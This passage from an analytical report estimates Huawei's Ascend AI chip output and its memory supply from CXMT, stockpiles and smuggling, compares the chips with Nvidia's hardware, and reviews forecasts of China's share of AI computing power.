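Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says readers should treat it as a scenario. One reason for doubt is that a distributor's revenue can jump for lawful reasons, especially when memory prices are rising fast. According to another SemiAnalysis report, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), CXMT's average selling price rose by 57 percent in the first quarter of 2026, after two quarters of even faster growth.

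The volume estimate depends as much on the assumed price as on the revenue. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the old price. At $4,000, the same stack costs $167 per GB. The broker's price presumably includes large markups that distributors don't receive. But if distributors' own prices doubled, Epoch AI's method would overstate the volume by a factor of two.

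The method can also miss smuggling altogether because it covers only two companies. Patel and colleagues say revenue at the distributors they were watching returned to normal after they publicised the trade, and they believe this route has closed. But Wang and colleagues think Chinese firms were still obtaining foreign HBM in mid-2026. According to Stan, The Information could not establish the full extent of the trade either. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information they comply with export rules.

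### How much HBM CXMT could make

Once the stockpile is gone, Chinese chip designers will depend on smuggling and on domestic HBM, which for now comes mostly from CXMT. Wang and colleagues published the most detailed forecast of CXMT's HBM output in June 2026. They start from CXMT's total DRAM capacity and estimate how much of it goes to HBM, because the dies in HBM are DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that CXMT makes for phones and computers.

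| End of year | CXMT's total wafers per month | Wafers per month for HBM | Share for HBM | HBM wafers started in time for that year's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 110,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 385,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 725,000 |

The last column is calculated from their figures using two timing rules from Epoch AI. First, each capacity figure describes the end of the year, so CXMT has much less capacity for most of that year. Second, a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity was 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025 and then grew linearly, CXMT started about 110,000 HBM wafers in that period. In Epoch AI's model, the two rules together cut Huawei's estimated 2026 output from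 domestic HBM by a factor of four.

Most of the memory made on those wafers is not usable. Wang and colleagues model HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, in stacks of eight dies ("8-high"). They use a front-end yield (the share of memory dies that work) of 35 percent and a back-end yield (for stacking and packaging them) of 70 percent, for a combined yield of about 25 percent.

Taller stacks are harder to make. If 70 percent of 8-high stacks survive and each layer fails independently at the same rate, each layer succeeds about 96 percent of the time, and only 59 percent of 12-high stacks would survive. The real figure is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues expect cracking, warping and heat to get worse as stacks grow.

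Huawei will also have to share CXMT's HBM with other Chinese companies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 70 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others increase production of their own chips. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

By this estimate, the number of HBM wafers available for finished chips grows 3.5-fold from 2026 to 2027, but the number of Huawei's top chips may hardly grow. The 950DT, the HBM version of the Ascend 950, needs 96 GB of HBM in the configuration that Epoch AI assumes for 2026. Its successor, the 960DT, has up to 288 GB, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026). Tripling the memory per chip would use up nearly all of the increase in wafers unless CXMT's yields improve.

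#### Will CXMT want to make it?

CXMT has a strong commercial reason to make less HBM than this forecast assumes. Wang and colleagues calculate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, and at much higher margins. Ordinary memory earned CXMT about 99 percent of its revenue in 2025, and its operating margin reached roughly 70 percent in early 2026. Its stock market prospectus does not mention HBM among the projects the offering would fund.

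Wang and colleagues still expect rapid growth because they assume the government will push CXMT to serve China's AI industry. The assumption is reasonable, since state-backed funds own well over 30 percent of the company, but it makes the projected growth from 5,000 to 100,000 wafers depend on a political judgement at least as much as on engineering. Epoch AI takes these wafer figures as inputs, so its agreement with SemiAnalysis about domestic HBM is not independent confirmation.

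The total capacity figures are better supported. According to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, Morgan Stanley also expects about 500,000 wafers a month by 2028.

### Rebuilding the estimate of 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI's median for Huawei's 2026 production adds up four groups of chips, each with its own source of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
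|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The 430,000 chips are the sum of 280,000 from the stockpile calculation and 150,000 from the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used the HBM smuggled in 2025 in that year's 910Cs, which left an equivalent amount of the stockpile for 2026.

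Huawei can't simply move the old stacks into its newer chip, the 950DT. Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, an older generation, in 16 GB stacks. The 950DT has room for four stacks and needs 24 GB from each, with a total bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI therefore assigns the stockpile to the 910C and only newer memory to the 950DT.

The largest number in the table, 750,000, comes from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's shipping plans rather than from a memory calculation. Epoch AI then checked that CXMT made enough LPDDR to make the number plausible. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. Half of Epoch AI's total came from Huawei's own plans, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

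The 950DT figures depend on which version Huawei sells. Huawei also lists a 144 GB version, probably made with 12-high stacks. If it sold only that version, the same amount of memory would be enough for 213,000 chips instead of 320,000, even if CXMT could build the taller stacks equally well. Epoch AI assumes the smaller version because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing 8-high stacks.

If Huawei made none of the 950DTs in the table, its total would fall by only about a fifth, to 1.18 million. A count of chips could therefore roughly match the forecast even if China's domestic HBM had failed completely.

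### The 950PR's cheaper memory

Half of the estimated chips avoid the HBM limit because Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which an AI model processes the user's whole prompt at once. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. In prefill, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and uses them on many tokens together, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. In decode, it has to read the weights again for each new token, so memory bandwidth matters more.

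Suppose a chip holds 100 GB of weights and must read all of them for each token it generates. Huawei's roadmap gives the 950PR a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, enough to read the weights 16 times a second. The 950DT uses the same processor dies but has 4 TB/s, enough for 40 times a second. Each read can serve many users at once, so total output is higher than 16 or 40 tokens a second, but the 950PR would still generate tokens at only 40% of the 950DT's speed.

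The Atlas 350, the card Huawei launched with the 950PR chip, has slightly less memory and bandwidth than the roadmap listed for the chip. TechRadar's *Huawei reveals its latest Nvidia H20 killer* reports 112 GB and up to 1.4 TB/s, compared with 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s in the roadmap.

Sources disagree about what kind of memory Huawei's HiBL 1.0 is. Huawei describes it as "our proprietary, low-cost HBM", and several news outlets also call it HBM. Epoch AI compares it to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have designed something custom that is neither HBM nor LPDDR.

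The quantities support Epoch AI's reading. At 112 GB each, 750,000 chips need 84 million GB, while the 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM need 23 million GB. If HiBL were ordinary HBM, some Chinese factory would have to make several times as much HBM as analysts think the whole country can produce.

LPDDR eases the limit because CXMT already makes it in volume and doesn't have to build the tall stacks that ruin so much of its HBM. But phone and computer makers want the same wafers, and memory prices have risen steeply. TrendForce reports that the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT. The two chips use the same processor dies, so the price difference mostly reflects how much buyers will pay for faster memory.

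Analysts disagree about how far Huawei can take this substitution. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that LPDDR is unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning, and for running models at large scale. Epoch AI is less dismissive, because a data centre can use 950PRs for prefill and save its 950DTs for decode. But it saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company would use such memory again.

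The specifications that unwire.hk reports for the next generation suggest otherwise. The 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, has 192 GB of memory and 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth. Its bandwidth per GB is exactly the same as the 950PR's in the roadmap, and well under half the 960DT's. Huawei calls this memory HBM too, but the 960PR may well be another chip planned around the slower kind.

### Is anyone in China making HBM in volume?

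Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that, as of late November 2026, CXMT had supplied samples of HBM3 to Huawei and of HBM3E to several chip designers. Its HBM3E was still in risk production, an early run that a manufacturer makes before fully qualifying the process.

Reported start dates for CXMT's HBM3E production vary with what counts as production. In September, TrendForce relayed a report that CXMT had begun making HBM3E on a small scale. At the end of October, a Reuters story in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, said limited production would start within two months. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing samples and could use the memory in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

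Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In June, Wang and colleagues had modelled a yield of about 25 percent for the older HBM3 and expected lower yields for newer versions, so CXMT may be slightly ahead of their assumption. Although the product is called HBM3E, one of the sources told Reuters that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT is going ahead anyway because Chinese designers can't get enough memory elsewhere. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times in November that CXMT could not yet mass-produce HBM profitably.

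This makes Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM in 2026 look high. Those chips would contain nearly a million HBM stacks, and making them would take about 1.2 million if a fifth of packages fail. HBM3E that enters limited production in November or December would come too late for most of the chips. Most would therefore have to use HBM3, and Wang and colleagues thought in June that CXMT was still struggling to supply even the 8-high version reliably. XMC's contribution, about 28,000 of the 240,000 chips under Epoch AI's assumptions, is also doubtful. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line has produced anything.

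CXMT's packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, could add HBM packaging capacity in 2027. Tom's Hardware gives the plant's capacity as about 30,000 units a month without defining a unit. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could package all of the HBM that Wang and colleagues expect at the end of 2026. If it is a finished stack, a full year's output would be enough for only 90,000 950DTs before packaging losses.

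Huawei's own-brand memory could change this assessment. The 950DT uses memory that Huawei calls HiZQ 2.0. Huawei has no memory factory of its own and has not disclosed who makes HiZQ or where. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to have custom HBM that departs from the industry standard, so CXMT may be supplying more than its public products suggest. HiZQ may also contain foreign dies.

According to Stan's summary of The Information, Huawei has told some customers that its next-generation chip, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. The chip is due in the first quarter of 2027. Making 100,000 of them entirely with foreign HBM would take about 36 million GB, including packaging losses. That is more than the 30 million GB that Epoch AI's method implies for all HBM smuggling in 2025. Either smuggling has grown a lot,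 or Huawei will make few 960DTs at first.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. Its researchers will present a stack with a 4,096-bit interface, twice the width of the HBM4 standard, at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The paper's title describes five layers bonded together as whole wafers, which is not how HBM is usually built. unwire.hk notes that the manufacturer and yield are undisclosed, and UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface* says it is unclear whether Huawei can make the design economically. A teardown of the 950DT would be more useful to forecasters than the paper, because it could identify who made the memory Huawei uses now.

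## Comparing Chinese and American chips and systems

Even with an accurate count of Huawei's chips, we would not know how much work they can do. Depending on the measure, Huawei's Ascend 950DT can look nearly seven times weaker than Nvidia's B300, a leading chip from 2025, or about equal to it.

### Putting different chips on one scale

The most common measure of a chip is its peak arithmetic speed, the number of calculations it could make each second if it never had to wait for data. One PFLOPS is a million billion calculations a second. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, usually 16 (FP16), 8 (FP8) or 4 (FP4). Halving the number of bits reduces precision but typically doubles the speed of a chip designed for the shorter format. A trained model can often run in FP4, but training usually needs more precision.

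In FP4, the B300 peaks at 13.5 PFLOPS and the 950DT at 2, a gap Epoch AI puts at 6.75 times. The gap is probably closer to five times in FP8, where the 950DT reaches 1 PFLOPS. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 2.5 PFLOPS for the B300 in FP16, which implies about 5 in FP8 if its speed doubles from FP16 to FP8, as the H100's does.

To adjust for number format, US export rules calculate a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the format. Huawei's 910C scores 752 × 16, or about 12,000, while the newer 950 scores 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. CFR concluded from such figures that Huawei's chips were getting worse, possibly because SMIC was struggling to make them. But the 950's dies are 40 percent smaller, so a drop of a third is not surprising.

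H100-equivalents show the same decline, from 0.76 for the 910C to 0.51 for the 950. The 950's figure is based on FP8 speed, but the 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI compares its FP16 speed with the H100's. Neither figure reflects the 950's advantage from supporting shorter formats. Its FP4 speed is 2.7 times the 910C's FP16 speed, which benefits customers whose models can run in FP4.

The B300's lead in memory bandwidth, which matters most in decode, is only two to one. Epoch AI assumed prices of $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, which had no official price. At those prices, the gap per dollar is even smaller. The last two rows of the table use a more recent price for the 950DT.

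| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75× |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2× |
| FP4 arithmetic per dollar, 950DT at $20,000 | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4× |
| Bandwidth per dollar, 950DT at $20,000 | 0.20 GB/s | 0.20 GB/s | none |
| FP4 arithmetic per dollar, 950DT at $37,255 | 0.05 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 6.3× |
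| Bandwidth per dollar, 950DT at $37,255 | 0.11 GB/s | 0.20 GB/s | 1.9× |

Huawei's price rise in September 2026 ended the parity on bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT now costs at least $37,255, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, cites a Bloomberg source that puts Nvidia's B200 at about the same price.

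These comparisons matter more for Huawei's prospects abroad than at home, because Chinese companies can't legally import a B200 or B300. Huawei's cheaper 950PR is better value than the 950DT, based on specifications. At 80,000 yuan, or about $12,000, it offers half as much FP4 arithmetic and two-thirds as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR is better compared with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has almost identical specifications.

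### Four years behind or 17 times weaker?

Arithmetic gaps are larger than bandwidth gaps partly because arithmetic improves faster. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took about 3.3 years. A lag in years can be converted into a ratio:

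gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A company four years behind Nvidia would therefore be 7 times behind on arithmetic but only 2.3 times behind on bandwidth. Those numbers are close to the actual gaps between the B300 and the 950DT.

The same reasoning explains why forecasters can describe Huawei as both "three to four years behind" and "17 times weaker". Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100, reaches about 2 PFLOPS in its fastest format, FP8. Huawei's 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS in its fastest format, FP4. Nvidia's Rubin, due at the end of 2026, reaches 35 PFLOPS in FP4. That makes Rubin about 17.5 times as fast as both the 950 and the H100, which Nvidia was selling four years earlier.

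The performance ratio between American and Chinese chips can also grow while the lag in years stays the same. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, but it projected that the gap in arithmetic performance would grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. Nvidia's performance rises 2.6 times in a single step from the B300 to Rubin, so a lag of the same number of years now means a larger gap in performance.

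Some of that progress comes from switching to shorter number formats, which Nvidia can't keep doing. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. It also makes Huawei look better in the comparison with the H100. In FP8, the 950 is only half as fast as the H100, so its lag is more than four years.

The ratio also depends on which chips and figures the forecaster picks. Nvidia lists a second FP4 speed for Rubin, 50 PFLOPS for running models, and using it raises the gap with the 950 from 17.5 times to 25 times. CFR's estimate for late 2027 is 17 times. Chris McGuire, the former US official who wrote that estimate, had compared the chips that Nvidia and Huawei planned to release in 2027 a few months earlier, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and put the gap at 26 times.

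### Forecasting from company roadmaps

All these forecasts rely on roadmaps, in which companies announce the speeds and release dates of future chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, presented a three-year roadmap in a September 2025 speech (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*), and Huawei revised it a year later. The table combines the revised roadmap, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, with Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia.

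| Chip | Due | FP4 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Q4 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 (previously Q4) | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 (previously Q4) | 8 (previously 4) | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14 (previously 8) | 14.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 (previously 2027) | 35 to 70 | 22 to 41 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 28 | 38.4 |

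Nvidia's Feynman generation should also arrive in 2028. Epoch AI expects it to use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process and to stack processor dies vertically. Huawei does not plan to stack dies this way in its Ascend chips until 2030.

The revisions make the 17-fold forecast for 2027 look too high, at least in FP4. If both companies keep to their schedules, Rubin will be about 9 times as fast as the 960DT and 4 times as fast as the 960PR. Before Huawei revised its roadmap, Epoch AI estimated a four-year lag because the 970, due in late 2028 with 8 PFLOPS, would be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Huawei now promises 8 PFLOPS from the 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, which would cut that lag to less than three years.

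The improvement is much smaller for training. Both 960 chips still have an FP8 speed of 2 PFLOPS, which only matches the H100 from 2022. Huawei lowered the 970's FP8 speed from 4 PFLOPS to 3.6 while raising its FP4 speed by three-quarters. However, the 960DT would pass the B200 in memory bandwidth little more than two years after the B200 appeared. Huawei's lag in 2027 could therefore be anything from two years to more than four, depending on whether we compare memory bandwidth or FP8 speed.

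#### How far can a roadmap be trusted?

Huawei can't get most of its planned gains from better manufacturing. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950. The 970 will probably move to N+4, which should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Huawei must therefore put more silicon into each package or use it more efficiently.

Tom's Hardware thinks Huawei substantially reworked how the 960PR handles short numbers, which would explain why its FP4 speed doubled while its FP8 speed didn't change. Redesigning the circuits costs less than doubling the silicon in each chip, which would at least halve the number of chips from each wafer.

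Huawei has a decent record so far of meeting its announced dates. The 950PR arrived in the quarter Huawei had promised, though on a card with slightly less memory and bandwidth than planned. Reports about unannounced chips deserve less trust. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman listed an "Ascend 920" as that year's leading Chinese chip, based on reports that it would launch in the second half of the year. Huawei's roadmap two months later included no 920 between the 910C and the 950.

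A release date also doesn't tell us when customers can buy a chip in volume. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed around the 950DT, and Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), a press release from 17 September, described the system as already in "large-scale commercial use". Yet Xu told reporters at the same event that 950DT systems were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Huawei, 2026). Perhaps the systems in use contain 950PRs. Either way, the 960DT is due just as the 950DT becomes widely available, so the newer chip may reach few customers in early 2027.

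Nvidia's plans change too. Rubin Ultra has been delayed, and Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia may cut the chip's memory from about 1,000 GB to as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce. A forecaster who discounts Huawei's roadmap but takes Nvidia's at face value will overestimate the gap between their chips.

### Can larger systems make up for weaker chips?

Huawei argues that customers should compare whole systems, such as its CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the NVL72. In each, software can treat all the chips as one machine. Multiplying Blablová and Rahman's figures for single chips by the number of chips gives the following totals, with 910Cs in the CloudMatrix and B200s in the NVL72:

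| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| FP16 arithmetic | 289 PFLOPS | 162 PFLOPS | 1.8 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power rating of the AI chips alone | 269 kW | 72 kW | 3.7 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix has more total arithmetic throughput, memory and bandwidth than Nvidia's NVL72, but it needs more than five times as many chips and does about half as much arithmetic per watt. Its lead in arithmetic also depends on the number format. Its 910C chips don't support FP4, in which an NVL72 with B300s reaches 972 PFLOPS, more than three times CloudMatrix's FP16 total.

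Huawei's claims for the much larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD need similar care. Xu said in 2025 that the system, with up to 8,192 chips, would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. But the 144 referred to dies, and Nvidia has since renamed the system NVL72 because it contains 72 finished chips. Huawei would therefore use 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power. By Huawei's own figures, then, each Nvidia chip is 17 times as powerful as each Huawei chip, which is consistent with the ratio that Huawei's critics quote.

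The SuperPoD that Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 AI cards, an eighth of the advertised maximum, according to Tom's Hardware.

#### What peak figures leave out

Adding up chips' peak speeds ignores the time they spend waiting for each other. In training, thousands of chips must repeatedly exchange results before they can continue. If a job takes 60 seconds of arithmetic and then 40 seconds of communication, doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would shorten it from 100 seconds to 70, not 50.

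The main technical case for Huawei's approach is that connecting more chips in each SuperPoD reduces the time lost to communication. The company says communication takes over 40 percent of training time in traditional clusters. In its simulation, a cluster of 100,000 chips used 2.75 times as much of its peak arithmetic capacity when built from 4,000-chip SuperPoDs instead of eight-chip servers. A result based on eight-chip servers is hard to apply to Nvidia, whose racks already connect 72 chips. The gain also requires a very slow starting point. Eliminating communication that takes 40 percent of training time would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For faster communication alone to produce a gain of 2.75 times, the eight-chip servers would have to spend at least 64 percent of their time on it.

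Nvidia's network is much slower between racks than within them, a weakness Huawei can exploit. The 72 Blackwell chips in an NVL72 rack can each send 900 GB/s to the others simultaneously, but only 100 GB/s outside the rack. In *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), a Chinese account of the September roundtable, Xu pointed to the same drop, counting traffic in both directions. He said Huawei's UnifiedBus network carries up to 800 GB/s between racks, which would be four times Nvidia's rate if Huawei also counts both directions.

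Huawei can't give thousands of chips full-speed access to each other. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy in which 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a group and eight groups make up the full system. Data travelling between distant chips passes through several shared links, which can become congested. The bandwidth Huawei advertises is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, so it doesn't show how quickly data crosses it. Bisection bandwidth, the rate at which half of the system can send data to the other half, would be a better test, but Huawei hasn't published it.

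The benefit of a large system depends on the model. Many recent models are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each token. A SuperPoD can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and compute. The chips exchange small messages, which suits a network with many links of modest bandwidth. A model that constantly moves large amounts of data between distant chips would benefit much less.

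Larger systems also need more switches and optical parts, which use power and can fail. Huawei's newest design, the Atlas 960E, puts the optical parts close to the processors. Huawei says this replaces 48,000 conventional optical modules and saves more than 550 kilowatts. The system holds up to 4,096 chips, compared with 15,488 in the Atlas 960 that Huawei announced a year earlier.

McGuire thinks Huawei's main constraint is how many systems it can make, not how well it networks its chips, and told ChinaTalk that US government analysts had simply assumed it could connect the chips without any loss. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip systems by September 2026, up from 300 a year earlier. Even assuming high chip production, CFR expected fewer than 5,000 of these systems and about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

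### Software and real-world performance

Software can change a chip's useful speed as much as a new generation of hardware can. Epoch AI cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, dates from 2007, and most AI developers learned on it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger. Blablová and Rahman report that developers complain of bugs, frequent crashes and poor documentation, and that Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them move their code. Over 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in their data were trained on Western hardware.

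In the most quoted measurement of real performance, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100. Based on its specifications, it should reach 76 percent, so it loses about a fifth of its expected relative performance in practice. Software probably accounts for much of the loss, but the test doesn't separate the effect of software from that of hardware limits such as memory.

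DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100 is easy to misread. CFR also describes the H100 as "60 percent better", but the finding implies that it is 67 percent better. Blablová and Rahman take 60 percent of the H100's theoretical speed to get 593 TFLOPS for the 910C, or about 80 percent of its peak. But they also note that H100s reach only 700 to 750 TFLOPS in tests. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 TFLOPS, less than 60 percent of its peak.

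A forecaster can account for software by adjusting the gap in paper specifications for such losses. If the 950DT lost the same fifth of its performance relative to Nvidia, its FP4 gap with the B300 would grow from 6.75 times to about 8.5 times. This estimate is rough because the 950 has a new architecture. Its hardware supports CUDA's style of programming, which should make Nvidia code easier to adapt.

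Training has been harder for Huawei than running finished models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training requires many chips to work in sync for weeks, so one fault can stop the whole job. A company running a finished model can split requests among smaller groups of chips and tune the software for that one model.

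DeepSeek now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The plan is good evidence that Ascend chips are usable for running models, though DeepSeek had few alternatives. Leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips.

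Huawei says its software gap with Nvidia is closing. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip design arm HiSilicon, argues that newer programming languages let developers write code that works well on both companies' chips, and that top labs care less about CUDA than they did two years ago, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026). Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software could improve as export controls push more Chinese labs onto Ascend, because their engineers will find faults that Huawei can fix. Huawei has also made much of CANN open source so that outsiders can help. But Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

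The 950DT will be the next test. Xu called its results in training trials "pretty good" and expects many Chinese developers to train on it from 2027, but gave no figures.

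## Forecasts of total computing power

Most forecasts of China's total computing power compare Huawei's annual output with Nvidia's:

Huawei's share = (Huawei's chips × their average performance) ÷ (Nvidia's chips × their average performance)

CFR and Epoch AI calculate this share, while IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares Huawei with all American chip designers. The results for 2026 look similar.

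| Model | Compares Huawei with | Huawei's share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, December 2025 | Nvidia | 4% on high assumptions, half that on median ones |
| Epoch AI, updated September 2026 | Nvidia | just under 4%, or about 0.5% using only Chinese HBM |
| IFP, October 2025 | all US chip designers | 1 to 2% |

### More chips, but a smaller share

CFR's model is the simplest of the three. It takes chip performance from the two companies' roadmaps and assumes how many chips each will make. The high assumptions for Huawei are meant to be generous.

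| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, high assumptions | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chips as a share of Nvidia's | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Average Nvidia chip compared with average Huawei chip (implied) | about 4× | about 7× | about 20× |

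In CFR's forecast, Huawei's share of computing power falls even though its production grows faster than Nvidia's, because the average Nvidia chip improves so quickly. CFR assumes that each new Nvidia generation makes up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second. It also assumes that Huawei switches from the 910C to the lower-scoring 950.

Two of the assumptions for 2027 are now out of date. CFR assumed Huawei would make only 950s that year, but Huawei has since moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter, and that chip scores twice as high. If half of the 4 million chips were 960DTs, Huawei's share would be 3 percent. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has also slipped to 2028. If it was the new chip CFR expected in 2027, and is twice as fast as Rubin, the delay lowers Nvidia's total by about a sixth. Together, the two changes would raise Huawei's share to 3.6 percent, only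 slightly below its 2026 level. This estimate favors Huawei, because the 960DT needs far more memory per chip. Still, CFR's claim that Huawei's share is small is much more likely to hold than its claim that the share is shrinking.

CFR also calculates that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's computing power in 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold from 2025. A hundred times the 2025 figure of 800,000 is 80 million chips. That is 20 times the number that gives Huawei 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power, so it would reach about 40 percent.

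### Less of a memory gap, more of a performance gap

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share in 2026 at just under 4 percent, or 6 percent at the extremes of its confidence intervals, counting every source of memory. It then considers what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone.

For this second estimate, Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's output from memory too, assuming that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028. That makes it possible to split the gap between the companies into two parts:

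gap = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's usable HBM) × (Nvidia's computing power per GB ÷ Huawei's computing power per GB)

"Usable" HBM is what remains after losses in manufacturing and packaging.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total gap | about 200× | about 100× |
| Huawei's share | about 0.5% | about 1% |

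CXMT's expansion closes most of the memory gap, but Huawei's share only doubles because Nvidia gets much more computing power from each gigabyte of memory by 2028.

Some of that is Huawei's choice. The 960DT has twice the FP8 speed of the 950DT but up to three times the memory of the version that Epoch AI assumes for 2026, so its computing power per gigabyte is up to a third lower. Huawei could pair less memory with each processor, but it would then need more processor silicon for the same amount of memory, and SMIC's wafer output might become the limit again.

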